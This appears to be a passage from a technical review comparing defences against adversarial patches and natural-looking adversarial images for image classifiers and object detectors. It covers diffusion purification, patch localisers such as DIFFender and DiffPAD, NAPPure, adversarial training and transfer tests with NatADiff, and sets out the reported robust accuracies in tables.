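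Norm-bounded training sometimes helped against patches. It raised all three scores for Faster R-CNN, but it lowered FCOS's score against AdvPatch and gave DN-DETR no protection against clothing.

The benefit of adversarial training also depends on the size of the patch and the attacker's aim. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), from the same research group as PBCAT, reports that a Faster R-CNN trained on norm-bounded perturbations scored 55.5% against AdvPatch but 9.6% against a larger patch on a T-shirt. In another test, patches covering 10% of ImageNet photographs were designed to make a classifier trained the same way output a particular class. The attack failed on 75.8% of images when the target was "throne" and on 16.3% when it was "teddy bear".

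Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, optimised clothing without requiring a repeating or camouflage pattern. The norm-bounded Faster R-CNN scored 62.7% against clothing designed to attack an undefended detector and 6.0% against clothing designed to attack it specifically. When the clothes were printed, the attack success rates were 5.5% and 76.6%, respectively. They did not test PBCAT.

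The 2026 paper improves on norm-bounded training by adding a filter. The filter uses a wavelet transform to measure the contrast of local detail at several scales, then blurs regions where the contrast is unusually high. An attacker can avoid the filter by lowering the patch's contrast, but a lower-contrast patch is closer to what norm-bounded training covers. Under attacks adapted to the filter, training and filtering together scored 88.0% against AdvPatch, 62.0% against the T-shirt patch, 70.1% against AdvTexture and 54.6% against AdvCaT. PBCAT scored lower on AdvPatch and AdvTexture and slightly higher on AdvCaT. The comparison with PBCAT is indirect, but the two papers report nearly the same scores for norm-bounded training alone.

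### Natural-looking patches

Few of these experiments used patches that had to look natural. The best evidence on such patches comes from AdvCaT, which restricts the clothing to camouflage colours and shapes. PBCAT scored 26.0% to 56.8% against AdvCaT, so patch training can help even when an attacker designs a fairly natural pattern against the trained detector.

Li and colleagues also tested patches from NatPatch, an attack designed to produce natural-looking patches. The score was 54.4% for the ordinary detector and 86.3% with PBCAT, but the patches were made to attack the ordinary detector. The clothing tests by Zhang and colleagues show how far such a score can fall when the attacker optimises against the defended model. None of these studies optimised a natural-looking patch, as opposed to clothing, against a model trained on patches.

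## Controlled tests of diffusion purification on patches

Published tests of DiffPure against patches report robust accuracies from about 10% to more than 75%, depending largely on whether the attacker planned for the defence. Newer methods locate the patch and repaint only that area. They are much more robust to noise-like patches from an attacker who knows about the defence, but generally recover less of the accuracy lost to realistic stickers.

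### Noise patches and stickers on ImageNet

Kang and colleagues designed DIFFender, a diffusion-based defence, specifically for patches. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) extended this work in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, which compares DIFFender with DiffPure and other defences on 512 ImageNet photographs. Each patch covered 5% of the image.

Wei and colleagues used four attacks. AdvP (the patch attack of Brown and colleagues) and LaVAN optimise a noise-like pattern at a random position. Wei and colleagues made both adaptive by passing approximate gradients back through each defence, a method that can overstate robustness. GDPA uses a generative network to optimise a patch's pattern and position. RHDE searches for the most damaging place to put ready-made stickers, such as cartoon characters. They did not adapt GDPA or RHDE to the defences.

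The table also includes SAC, which uses a trained network to outline patches, and Jedi, which looks for regions with unusually high entropy (roughly, irregular detail).

| Classifier and defence | Unaltered | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, none | 100.0% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 64.8% | 39.8% |
| Inception-v3, DiffPure | 65.2% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 67.6% | 44.9% |
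| Inception-v3, SAC | 92.8% | 84.2% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 41.0% |
| Inception-v3, Jedi | 92.2% | 67.6% | 20.3% | 74.6% | 47.7% |
| Inception-v3, DIFFender | 91.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% | 75.0% | 53.5% |
| Swin-S, none | 100.0% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 78.1% | 51.6% |
| Swin-S, DiffPure | 74.6% | 18.4% | 26.2% | 77.7% | 62.3% |
| Swin-S, DIFFender | 93.8% | 94.5% | 85.9% | 82.4% | 70.3% |

DiffPure gave little protection against AdvP and LaVAN, and it caused many errors on unaltered photographs. The test set makes this second problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it contains only images that the undefended classifier labels correctly, so DiffPure had no mistakes to correct.

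RHDE is a weaker attack than AdvP, since it leaves the undefended Inception-v3 with 39.8% accuracy instead of 0%. It is therefore fairer to compare the share of lost accuracy that a defence recovers. RHDE's stickers lowered Inception-v3's accuracy by 60.2 points, and DIFFender recovered 13.7 of them, or about 23%. AdvP lowered it by 100 points, and DIFFender recovered 88.3.

| Share of lost accuracy recovered | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE stickers |
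|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, DiffPure | 10.5% | 7.6% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Inception-v3, DIFFender | 88.3% | 69.4% | 29.0% | 22.8% |
| Swin-S, DiffPure | 17.1% | 23.5% | −1.8% | 22.1% |
| Swin-S, DIFFender | 94.4% | 85.4% | 19.6% | 38.6% |

The gap between 88% and 23% may exist because the sticker attack was weak, so it is not clear evidence that realism makes stickers hard to defend against. A weak attack mainly fools images that the classifier was already close to getting wrong, and these may be harder to repair. The GDPA results support this explanation. GDPA does not use realistic stickers, yet DIFFender recovered only 29% of the accuracy that Inception-v3 lost to it. On Swin-S, DIFFender did better against stickers than against GDPA. The attacker's knowledge cannot explain the gap, because AdvP had the advantage of adapting to the defence.

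Face recognition allows a closer comparison. Wei and colleagues attacked the network FaceNet with GDPA and the sticker attack RHDE, again without adapting either attack. GDPA reduced accuracy to 56.3% and RHDE to 42.8%. DIFFender recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to GDPA and 31% of that lost to RHDE, compared with 48% and 1% for SAC and 41% and 2% for Jedi. All three defences did much worse against the stickers. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the stickers' natural appearance and irregular shape, but their tests do not separate the effects of the two.

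### When the attacker ignores DiffPure

DiffPure looks far better against noise patches when the attacker targets only the classifier. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in *DiffPAD*, the paper on their own defence of that name, with JPEG compression as a simple comparison.

| Defence | ConvNeXt, unaltered | ConvNeXt, AdvP | ConvNeXt, LaVAN | Swin-V2, unaltered | Swin-V2, AdvP | Swin-V2, LaVAN |
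|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 83.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| JPEG | 77.3% | 74.9% | 73.9% | 77.0% | 74.9% | 74.3% |
| DiffPure | 76.4% | 74.3% | 74.5% | 76.9% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| DiffPAD | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 81.4% |

With DiffPure, adding a patch lowered accuracy by only one or two points, and nearly all the remaining loss came from the purification itself. JPEG compression worked about equally well, even though accuracy with it was only 0.4% against the adaptive version of AdvP in tests by Wei and colleagues. These noise patches evidently rely on fragile detail that almost any processing disturbs.

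DiffPure achieved this without erasing the patches. Fu and colleagues show purified pictures in which the pattern is still visible, and describe DiffPure as acting like a blur over the whole image. This fits the earlier calculation that purification keeps a patch's broad shapes and colours. The classifier often gets the right answer because the fine structure that misled it has changed. An adaptive attacker can look for a pattern that still fools the classifier after purification, which would explain why accuracy falls to between 10% and 26% in the other study.

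Stickers keep more of their effect than noise patches do when the attacker does not account for DiffPure. In Wei and colleagues' results, stickers lowered Inception-v3's accuracy by 60.2 points without a defence. With DiffPure, they lowered it by 20.3 points, from 65.2% on unaltered images to 44.9%. On Swin-S, DiffPure reduced the drop from 48.4 to 12.3 points. About a quarter to a third of the stickers' effect therefore survived, compared with less than 3% of the noise patches' effect in tests by Fu and colleagues.

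This fits the prediction that natural-looking changes survive purification more often than noise-like ones. A sticker with a fixed, ordinary design has no finely tuned pattern for purification to remove. But the two studies used different classifiers. RHDE also chooses where to place its stickers, so they may hide more important parts of the object than randomly placed patches do, and no purifier can recover hidden parts with certainty.

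### How DIFFender finds and repaints a patch

Wei and colleagues first tried DiffPure at several noise levels on a patched image. The patch remained at t* = 0.15 and 0.5, while 0.7 and 0.9 damaged the scene, so the trade-off in t* left no good setting. They also noticed that repeated denoising runs agreed over most of the picture but differed sharply where the patch was. They call this "adversarial anomaly perception", and DIFFender uses it to locate the patch:

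1. Add noise to the image up to t* = 0.5.
2. Use a text-guided diffusion model to predict the clean image in a single step, once with a prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt.
3. Measure where the two predictions differ, and average the result over three repetitions.
4. Mark the regions where the difference exceeds a threshold, then smooth and slightly enlarge the marked area.
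5. Repaint that area with the diffusion model, guided by the surrounding picture and a prompt such as "clean".

The single-step predictions are blurry, but they still show where the model is inconsistent. Only repainting needs the full sequence of denoising steps, and a system can skip repainting when it finds no patch. DIFFender can repaint the marked area from scratch without adding strong noise to the rest of the picture, which avoids the main weakness of DiffPure.

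Wei and colleagues suggest that the predictions differ because a patch is more complex than natural images, or because it is a meaningful object in an unsuitable place. The second explanation, which is the out-of-context argument from the theory, implies that DIFFender should find stickers too. The modest recovery on stickers suggests the signal is weaker for them, though errors in repainting could also contribute.

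Wei and colleagues replaced each of DIFFender's text prompts with 16 learned vectors, which they tuned on eight attacked images. The tuning penalises errors in the mask, differences between the repaired and original pixels, and differences between the features a network extracts from the two images. All eight images carried AdvP patches, but this explains little of DIFFender's better performance on AdvP than on stickers, because the gap was almost as large before tuning. With empty prompts and no tuning, accuracy on Inception-v3 was 76.4% against AdvP (a recovery of 76%) and 47.0% against stickers (a recovery of 12%).

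Most of the benefit comes from finding the patch. When Wei and colleagues set the marked pixels to zero instead of repainting them, accuracy fell by only 4.3 points against AdvP, to 84.0%, and by 5.5 points against stickers, to 48.0%.

Larger patches are harder to repair. The prompts had been tuned only on patches covering 5% of the image:

| Patch size (AdvP, Inception-v3) | No defence | SAC | DIFFender |
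|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64.3% | 81.8% | 86.1% |
| 1% | 50.8% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| 15% | 0.0% | 34.8% | 56.6% |

Wei and colleagues also put printed patches on real objects from ten ImageNet classes. When the objects were filmed from the front, the classifier was right in 28.9% of video frames without a defense and 80.9% with DIFFender. At other angles and distances, its accuracy with DIFFender was between 73.8% and 77.7%. These figures are for patches with meaningless patterns, and the study gives only example pictures for natural-looking stickers.

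### How DiffPAD locates a patch by lowering the resolution

DiffPAD shrinks the image by a factor of four and then uses a diffusion model to restore the full resolution, rather than comparing several denoised versions. Most of the photograph comes back nearly unchanged, but the restored patch differs strongly from the original because shrinking destroys its fine pattern.

DiffPAD estimates the patch's area by counting the pixels that differ between the restored image and the input by more than a threshold. It then slides a square window of that area across the image to find where it contains the most changed pixels, and the diffusion model repaints that square. The whole procedure requires two diffusion runs and no text prompts.

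The threshold depends on the average restoration error in the image. Fu and colleagues motivate this with a version of DiffPure's Theorem 3.2, which bounds the distance between the input and the purified image by

2ε|A| + terms that do not depend on the patch

where |A| is the area of the patch and ε limits the change to its pixels. An upper bound that grows with the area does not prove that the error itself grows. The bound is also loose, since the L2 size of a patch with a fixed change per pixel grows only with the square root of its area. The better support is experimental. Fu and colleagues found the best threshold for patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of the image, with two attacks and two classifiers, and it rose in a roughly straight line with the error. The estimated patch regions also matched the true ones well, with an overlap of 80% to 87% of the total area the two covered.

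Without the localisation step, DiffPAD kept only 70.7% accuracy on ConvNeXt under AdvP, less than JPEG compression did. Locating the patch but leaving it masked gave 80.7%, and repainting it gave 82.3%. As with DIFFender, locating the patch matters more than repainting it.

Under adaptive attacks on Inception-v3, DiffPAD kept 90.0% accuracy against AdvP and 88.3% against LaVAN. The LaVAN result is 16.4 points higher than DIFFender's. Fu and colleagues took DIFFender's figures from its paper instead of running it themselves, so differences in test set-up may explain part of the gap.

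DiffPAD has two limits that matter for realistic stickers. It assumes that a square can enclose the patch, which may fail for long or irregular shapes such as eyeglass frames. It also relies on the patch having detail that is hard to restore. Shrinking and restoring a sticker with a few plain blocks of colour might leave it almost unchanged, in which case DiffPAD would not detect it. Fu and colleagues did not test such stickers.

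Patch localisers such as SAC and Jedi cannot replace DiffPure against faint noise. Under a norm-bounded PGD attack on Inception-v3, accuracy was 64.6% with DiffPure, 2.8% with SAC and 5.6% with Jedi. Fu and colleagues also tested DiffPAD's restoration step without its localisation, and accuracy was 51.1%. DiffPAD takes 2.45 seconds per image and DiffPure takes 8.59, while SAC and Jedi each take about 0.3.

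### Estimating the picture and the patch together

Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, treat purification as the problem of finding a clean image x and a perturbation v that together explain the attacked image x_adv. Let f(x, v) be the result of applying v to x. NAPPure searches for the x and v that minimise

E‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ₁·φ(v) + λ₂·‖x_adv − f(x, v)‖²

Here n is random noise of strength σ and D is a diffusion model's denoiser. The expression has three parts:

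- The first term is small when the denoiser can recover x from a noisy copy, which indicates that the diffusion model considers x a probable image.
- The function φ penalises large perturbations.
- The last term is small when applying v to x reproduces the attacked image.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. NAPPure starts with the attacked image and no perturbation, then alternates between improving x and improving v, usually for 500 steps.

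For a patch, v contains the pattern, position and size, and φ is the size. In the formulas for an ideal purifier, the penalty for changing a pixel grows with the square of the change, which makes a high-contrast patch hard for ordinary purification to remove. NAPPure avoids this problem because the patch accounts for the covered pixels, so the clean image can take any value there and the diffusion model fills the area to match the surroundings. Position and size do not have useful gradients, so Nan and colleagues train a small network to imitate pasting a patch.

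NAPPure requires the perturbation type in advance, because f differs for patches, blur and distortion. A version called NAPPure-joint combines four types and learns how strongly to apply each, but it cannot represent a type the developer left out.

Nan and colleagues compared NAPPure with DiffPure, adversarial training and LM, an earlier purifier that makes an image more probable under a diffusion model. They tested each defence on 512 images of German traffic signs and 512 CIFAR10 images, all 32 by 32 pixels. The patch was a 7-by-7 square in the centre. The attacker had full access to each defence, and for adversarial training, they trained a separate network for each type of attack.

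| Robust accuracy | Blur | Patch | Distortion | Additive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, no defence | 57.4% | 13.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Signs, adversarial training | 61.7% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 47.9% |
| Signs, DiffPure | 61.5% | 46.3% | 21.9% | 60.7% |
| Signs, LM | 53.3% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 79.1% |
| Signs, NAPPure | 86.9% | 74.2% | 51.4% | 83.2% |
| Signs, NAPPure-joint | 76.2% | 57.2% | 37.4% | 66.4% |
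| CIFAR10, no defence | 9.6% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR10, adversarial training | 20.1% | 76.4% | 14.3% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR10, DiffPure | 59.4% | 69.7% | 23.1% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR10, LM | 60.2% | 36.1% | 13.1% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR10, NAPPure | 66.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR10, NAPPure-joint | 60.5% | 76.4% | 25.4% | 76.6% |

On traffic signs, LM raised accuracy under additive noise from 3.1% to 79.1% but had no effect on patches. NAPPure used the same kind of diffusion model and reached 74.2% accuracy on patches. To remove a patch, a purifier therefore needs both a good image prior and a suitable description of what an attacker may have changed.

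NAPPure adapted fairly well to patch size on the signs, with 85.2% accuracy for 5-by-5 patches and 68.0% for 9-by-9. It was more sensitive to the number of steps. Accuracy under the 7-by-7 patch attack rose from 63.5% after 100 steps to 74.2% after 500, then fell to 60.7% after 1,000, probably because the search overfitted the perturbation. Nan and colleagues also applied weakened versions of all four perturbations to the same signs. NAPPure-joint kept 54.5% accuracy and DiffPure 30.0%.

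The attacker in these tests could fill the square with any pixels, so the patches did not have to look natural. A realistic sticker might be harder for NAPPure to remove. If the diffusion model already assigns the stickered picture a fairly high probability, removing the sticker improves the first term only a little, and the penalty on patch size may outweigh the gain.

### Why traffic signs and CIFAR10 give different rankings

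Against patches on traffic signs, DiffPure was much more accurate than adversarial training (46.3% vs. 19.9%). On CIFAR10, adversarial training was more accurate (76.4% vs. 69.7%). Each figure has a standard error of about two points with 512 images, so chance could explain part of the CIFAR10 difference, but it cannot explain why the better method changed between datasets.

Nan and colleagues say that sign recognition depends more on clear shape boundaries, and that blur, patches and distortion disturb these boundaries. A patch in the centre of a sign may also cover the number or arrow that identifies it. But this cannot account for an accuracy as low as 19.9%, because NAPPure reached 74.2% with a square of the same size in the same place. Most signs therefore kept enough visible information to be classified correctly.

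The adversarial training is a more likely cause. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, a road-sign network reached 97.0% when training and test patches shared one fixed position, although those patches stayed outside the central area. Nan and colleagues used a much smaller network for signs than for CIFAR10, and adversarial training generally needs large networks. Their CIFAR10 network also kept only 35.4% accuracy under additive noise of 8/255. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% under AutoAttack, which includes the attack used here. The comparison therefore probably understates what adversarial training can do.

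Nan and colleagues tested a 50-by-50 patch in the centre of ImageNet images, but did not test adversarial training. Accuracy was 7.8% without a defence, 43.0% with DiffPure and 48.1% with NAPPure. Wei and colleagues found accuracies of only 10.5% and 15.2% for DiffPure with patches of about the same relative size. The studies used different classifiers, diffusion models and attacks, any of which could account for the difference. The lower figures are the safer guide to how DiffPure would perform against an attacker who knows the defence.

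### A benchmark on object detectors

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences on a much wider range of patches. Their dataset contains 94,000 images with 94 types of patch, made with 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Most of the patches are designed to hide people from the detector.

Two of the attacks use patches designed to look natural. GNAP uses an image-generating network to make a picture of a dog, and DM-NAP uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a Pomeranian. NAPGuard is a defence built to find natural-looking patches, but on the detector YOLOv2 it did worse against DM-NAP (55.9% average precision for people) than against two conventional patches, T-SEA (72.9%) and AdvPatch (68.4%). The hardest patch of the four was TC-EGA (47.5%), a texture not meant to look natural. A natural appearance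 can make a patch harder to find, but so can other properties.

An earlier study suggested that natural-looking patches are difficult to defend against because their fine, high-frequency detail resembles the surrounding picture. Zheng and colleagues compared the frequency content of patches from five attacks and found little difference between natural-looking and other patches at high frequencies. They then measured the Fréchet Inception Distance between the sets of patches. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the distances were 57 to 75 among the three conventional attacks and 149 to 173 between those attacks and the two natural-looking ones.

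Their explanation is that natural-looking patches come from a different distribution than the patches developers used to train the defences. TC-EGA fits this explanation, because its patches against YOLOv2 were unusually far from those of every other attack and also got past defences that did well elsewhere.

In a more direct test, Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their varied dataset and evaluated them on two clothing attacks excluded from it. Against AdvCloak, SAC improved from 4.2% to 71.3% and NAPGuard from 52.2% to 73.2%. Adyolo, a detector with an extra class for patches, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4%. Retraining NAPGuard on Apricot, an older patch dataset, lowered its score to 43.9%. Variety in the training patches therefore matters a great deal for at least some defences. The results on these two attacks do not show whether retraining helps equally against natural-looking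 patches.

This explanation concerns localisers that learn from examples of patches, whereas the argument about image priors concerns diffusion models, which learn mainly from ordinary images. The distances also do not show that natural-looking patches are closer to clean images. For Faster R-CNN, the two natural-looking attacks were farther from the clean samples (156 and 159) than the conventional ones were (91 to 127). However, each natural-looking attack used a single dog design, and a set of similar dogs will differ from a varied set of photographs even if every dog looks real.

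The benchmark also covers patches with unusual shapes and designs:

| Average precision after defence | Square (T-SEA) | Rectangle (AdvCloak) | Dog shape (UPC) | Cartoon (LAPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 48.9% | 4.2% | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Jedi | 63.0% | 35.2% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| DIFFender | 57.4% | 27.4% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| NAPGuard | 78.5% | 52.2% | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| PAD | 79.9% | 59.0% | 84.2% | 85.3% |
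| NutNet | 81.9% | 64.1% | 82.8% | 83.4% |

PAD looks for regions that stand out from their surroundings, and NutNet uses a network trained to reconstruct only clean images. Neither needs examples of patches, and both did well on every patch design. The dog shape and the cartoon were not generally harder to defend against than the square, although that may be because they are weaker attacks. DIFFender's scores are uncertain because Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild part of it from incomplete code.

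Zheng and colleagues also found that how a defence fills the detected area had little effect, although black worked better than grey and repainting gave mixed results. Repainting helped more in the classification tests, possibly because detectors locate objects across the whole picture and depend less on a realistic repair than classifiers do.

### False detections and their cost

A patch localiser can also mistake an ordinary part of the scene for a patch. The repair may then remove something that the model needs. In the benchmark, the average precision on unaltered images was 92.7% without a defence and changed as follows:

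| Defence | Average over 11 detectors | DDETR, a transformer-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| SAC | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| NAPGuard | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| PAD | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| NutNet | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| Jedi | 87.9% | 84.7% |
| DIFFender | 86.6% | 76.3% |

Zheng and colleagues report that NutNet tends to mark parts of the background as patches. SAC caused almost no harm on unaltered images, but its original form missed most AdvCloak patches. Making a localiser more sensitive catches more patches but does more damage to ordinary scenes. This trade-off varies by design, since NutNet and PAD both protected the detection of people much better than SAC, with moderate harm on unaltered images.

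Fu and colleagues reduce false detections by leaving an image unchanged if its restoration error is below a fixed limit. DiffPAD still marks squares in some unaltered images, but these are usually small, and the repainted images look almost identical to the originals. On unaltered images, classifiers were 1.6 to 1.7 percentage points less accurate with DiffPAD than without it.

A diffusion model can do more damage to images unlike those it was trained on. Wei and colleagues applied the original DIFFender to infrared pictures of pedestrians, and the detector then missed people in 42.2% of the unattacked images. They reduced this to 7.0% by adapting the model to infrared photographs with ten examples and adding two training penalties suited to infrared images. With the same changes, one type of infrared patch succeeded on 14.8% of images instead of 84.4%.

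Whether a defence is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. On Inception-v3, DIFFender lowered accuracy by 8.6 points on unaltered images and raised it by 88.3 points under AdvP. If q is the share of images with a patch, the two effects balance when 8.6·(1 − q) = 88.3·q, which gives q ≈ 9%. For stickers, the gain is 13.7 points, so DIFFender breaks even at about 39%. DiffPure breaks even on stickers at about 87%. These figures are somewhat too high because the test set exaggerates the harm to unaltered images. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, although one successful attack on a car or an entrance gate may do more harm than many ordinary mistakes.

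## Transfer tests with semantic changes to the whole image

The attacks in this section recolour a photograph, redraw its contents or generate a new picture. Unlike a patch, they can change every pixel, so their success rates don't measure how often a patch would succeed. The tests can show whether natural-looking cues for the wrong class survive purification, and whether adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to them. In most of the tests, the attacker prepared the images on one network and knew nothing about the defence, so an attack may have failed only because it did not transfer.

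### How NatADiff generates its images

Collins and colleagues built NatADiff around misleading cues, like the snowbanks that led a classifier to label a school bus a snowplough. If separately trained networks learn the same cue from similar photographs, one picture can fool many of them.

NatADiff steers the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 as it generates a picture of the true class. A prompt that names both the true class and a wrong one adds some structure from the wrong class, and the gradient of one classifier, the source network, pushes the picture towards the wrong label. NatADiff averages that gradient over several transformed copies of the picture, so fine noise tends to cancel out and visible features remain. The targeted version picks the wrong class at random, while the untargeted version picks the class whose name is closest in meaning to the true one.

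Collins and colleagues tested the 2,000 pictures from each run on nine ImageNet networks. Five are convolutional networks, two of them adversarially trained, and four are transformers. The comparison includes PGD noise, the colour attack NCF, the content attack ACA and DiffAttack, which edits a photograph inside a diffusion model but keeps the result close to the original. This DiffAttack is unrelated to the 2023 paper of that name on attacking purifiers.

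### Transfer to adversarially trained networks

The table shows the share of images that each network mislabelled when ResNet-50 was the source network:

| Attack | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet, adversarially trained | Inception-v3, ordinary | Inception, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs) | 2.9% | 3.0% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| PGD noise | 5.2% | 4.9% | 11.8% | 8.1% |
| NCF | 37.3% | 28.2% | 33.4% | 31.2% |
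| DiffAttack | 52.5% | 35.3% | 47.1% | 43.3% |
| ACA | 52.7% | 49.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| NatADiff, targeted | 56.5% | 55.3% | 60.1% | 58.9% |
| NatADiff, untargeted | 72.1% | 65.3% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

On the adversarially trained ResNet, PGD noise succeeded on 4.9% of images, ACA on 49.8% and untargeted NatADiff on 65.3%. PGD noise did almost as badly on the undefended ResNet-152, with 5.2%. It fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.4% of the time but hardly transferred to any other network, so its low score on the adversarially trained ResNet is not evidence that adversarial training stops noise.

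When ordinary and adversarially trained networks faced the same attack, adversarial training made little difference against ACA and NatADiff. It seems to have helped the ResNet against DiffAttack and NCF, but the ordinary network in that comparison, ResNet-152, is closely related to the source network and may be easier to fool with these images for that reason. With Inception-v3 as the source, the adversarially trained ResNet was fooled more often than ResNet-152, on 30.0% of images versus 23.7% for DiffAttack and 70.1% versus 65.7% for untargeted NatADiff.

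Collins and colleagues conclude that adversarial training did not meaningfully protect against NatADiff. That is true of the two networks they tested, but the paper does not describe how they were trained. It cites a 2018 report on a competition in adversarial attacks and defences. The error rates on unaltered photographs suggest a mild form of training, since the adversarially trained ResNet made fewer mistakes (3.0%) than the ordinary ResNet-50 (5.3%). Strong norm-bounded training usually makes a network clearly less accurate on such photographs. In Amerehi and Healy (2025), *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 75.8% of unaltered photographs correctly and an adversarially trained one only 63.9%. The NatADiff results are therefore weak evidence about PGD training as Mądry and colleagues designed it. Repeating the test on the ImageNet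 networks listed by RobustBench would give much clearer evidence.

### The missing baseline for generated pictures

NCF, ACA and DiffAttack edit photographs, and the networks mislabelled an average of 5.7% of those photographs before any attack. NatADiff generates its pictures from scratch, so the right baseline would be the error rate on pictures that Stable Diffusion generates without an attack. Classifiers may mislabel many of those pictures too, because the pictures differ from ImageNet photographs in style and content.

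A test by Collins and colleagues suggests that this matters. They varied how strongly the source network's gradient steers the picture, with 50 targeted pictures per setting. At the weakest setting, the nine networks mislabelled an average of 29% to 34% of the pictures, depending on the source network. When the source was ResNet-50, it mislabelled 38%, and the others mislabelled between 26% and 38%. The gradient evidently had little effect at this setting, because it should mislead the source network most. The remaining errors probably came from the generator and from the prompt that names both classes. Perhaps a quarter to a third of NatADiff's pictures would fool a network without a classifier's gradient, though the samples are small.

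Other tests measured the effect of removing parts of NatADiff. Targeted attacks prepared on ResNet-50 succeeded against the adversarially trained ResNet 55.3% of the time with both the two-class prompt and the averaging over transformed copies, 48.7% without the prompt, and 44.1% without the averaging. Both parts are meant to add visible features of the wrong class, so these results give some support to the idea behind NatADiff, but most of the transfer remained when either part was missing.

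Collins and colleagues also used the Fréchet Inception Distance to measure how far the pictures lie from a collection of known natural errors. The distance was 94.7 for the unaltered photographs, 77.3 for targeted NatADiff and 95.9 for untargeted NatADiff. The untargeted version, which transfers best from ResNet-50, is no closer to natural errors by this measure than the unaltered photographs are.

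Poor picture quality can also raise the success rate. Targeted pictures prepared on the large transformer ViT-H had the highest average success, 73.2%, but many had visible flaws, which Collins and colleagues say inflated the figure.

### Transfer through DiffPure

Collins and colleagues repeated the test with DiffPure in front of each network. They report an average over all nine networks, which mixes the source network with the eight that the attacker never used. The averages for those eight are calculated here from the individual results:

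| Attack success | ResNet-50 (source), no defence | ResNet-50, DiffPure | Other eight networks, no defence | Other eight networks, DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD noise | 99.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% | 22.4% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 45.9% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| NCF | 74.8% | 68.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 60.8% | 49.6% | 56.8% |
| NatADiff, targeted | 96.9% | 56.3% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| NatADiff, untargeted | 99.3% | 71.3% | 64.3% | 59.2% |

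ACA succeeded on an average of 52.9% of images across all nine networks without DiffPure and 57.3% with it. DiffPure lowered the average for untargeted NatADiff from 68.2% to 60.5%. Adding adversarial training to DiffPure helped little, as untargeted NatADiff still fooled the adversarially trained ResNet with DiffPure on 61.0% of images.

DiffPure reduced every attack's success on ResNet-50, usually to a level not far above the average for the other eight networks. It seems to have removed much of the part of each perturbation that was tuned to ResNet-50 and left the errors that many networks share. This fits the argument that some natural-looking attacks exploit ordinary classifier errors, which a purifier would not be expected to correct. PGD noise consists almost entirely of the tuned part, so its success on ResNet-50 fell by 77 points.

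DiffPure causes errors of its own, so the rise in ACA's success does not mean that DiffPure strengthened the attack. The results include no row for unaltered photographs with DiffPure, but the PGD row is a usable substitute because the noise had barely affected the other eight networks. Their error rate on those images rose from 7.3% to 22.4% with DiffPure, so purification alone probably added about 15 points. Amerehi and Healy measured smaller accuracy losses, of 5 to 7 points, for three networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

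The missing row allows a rough correction. Without DiffPure, ACA's 49.6% error rate is 44 points above the 5.7% rate on unaltered photographs. With DiffPure, its 56.8% is 34 points above the 22.4% baseline. Subtracting the baselines overstates DiffPure's benefit, because some of the images it damaged were already misclassified because of ACA. If the two kinds of error occur independently, ACA alone causes errors on 47% of images without DiffPure and 44% with it. By either estimate, most of ACA's effect survived.

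DiffPure almost doubled NCF's success on the other eight networks, from 30.0% to 56.9%, which is more than DiffPure's own errors can easily explain. Collins and colleagues suggest that the unusual colours push the noisy image into a region where the diffusion model had little training data, so the reverse process fails to recover the picture. This is consistent with the original DiffPure paper, which acknowledges that the method cannot handle colour changes. The bell-curve calculation predicts that colour shifts survive purification, but not that purification makes them more effective.

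Averaging each network's predictions over cropped, rotated and grey copies of an image cut the success rate of PGD noise on ResNet-50 to 14.5%, but untargeted NatADiff still succeeded on 96.6% of images. NatADiff also averages its gradient over transformed copies when it generates images, so its images were in effect optimised against this defence, but not against DiffPure.

Collins and colleagues describe ViT-H as the strongest of the nine classifiers, and it also resisted the attack best. It mislabelled 47.8% of the untargeted NatADiff images with DiffPure applied, compared with 58.5% to 62.2% for the other seven networks that were not the source. This agrees with the prediction that better classifiers resist natural-looking attacks better. But ViT-H also made the most mistakes on the unaltered photographs in this test, 10.9%, so accuracy on those photographs does not predict resistance.

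### A purifier aimed at generated images

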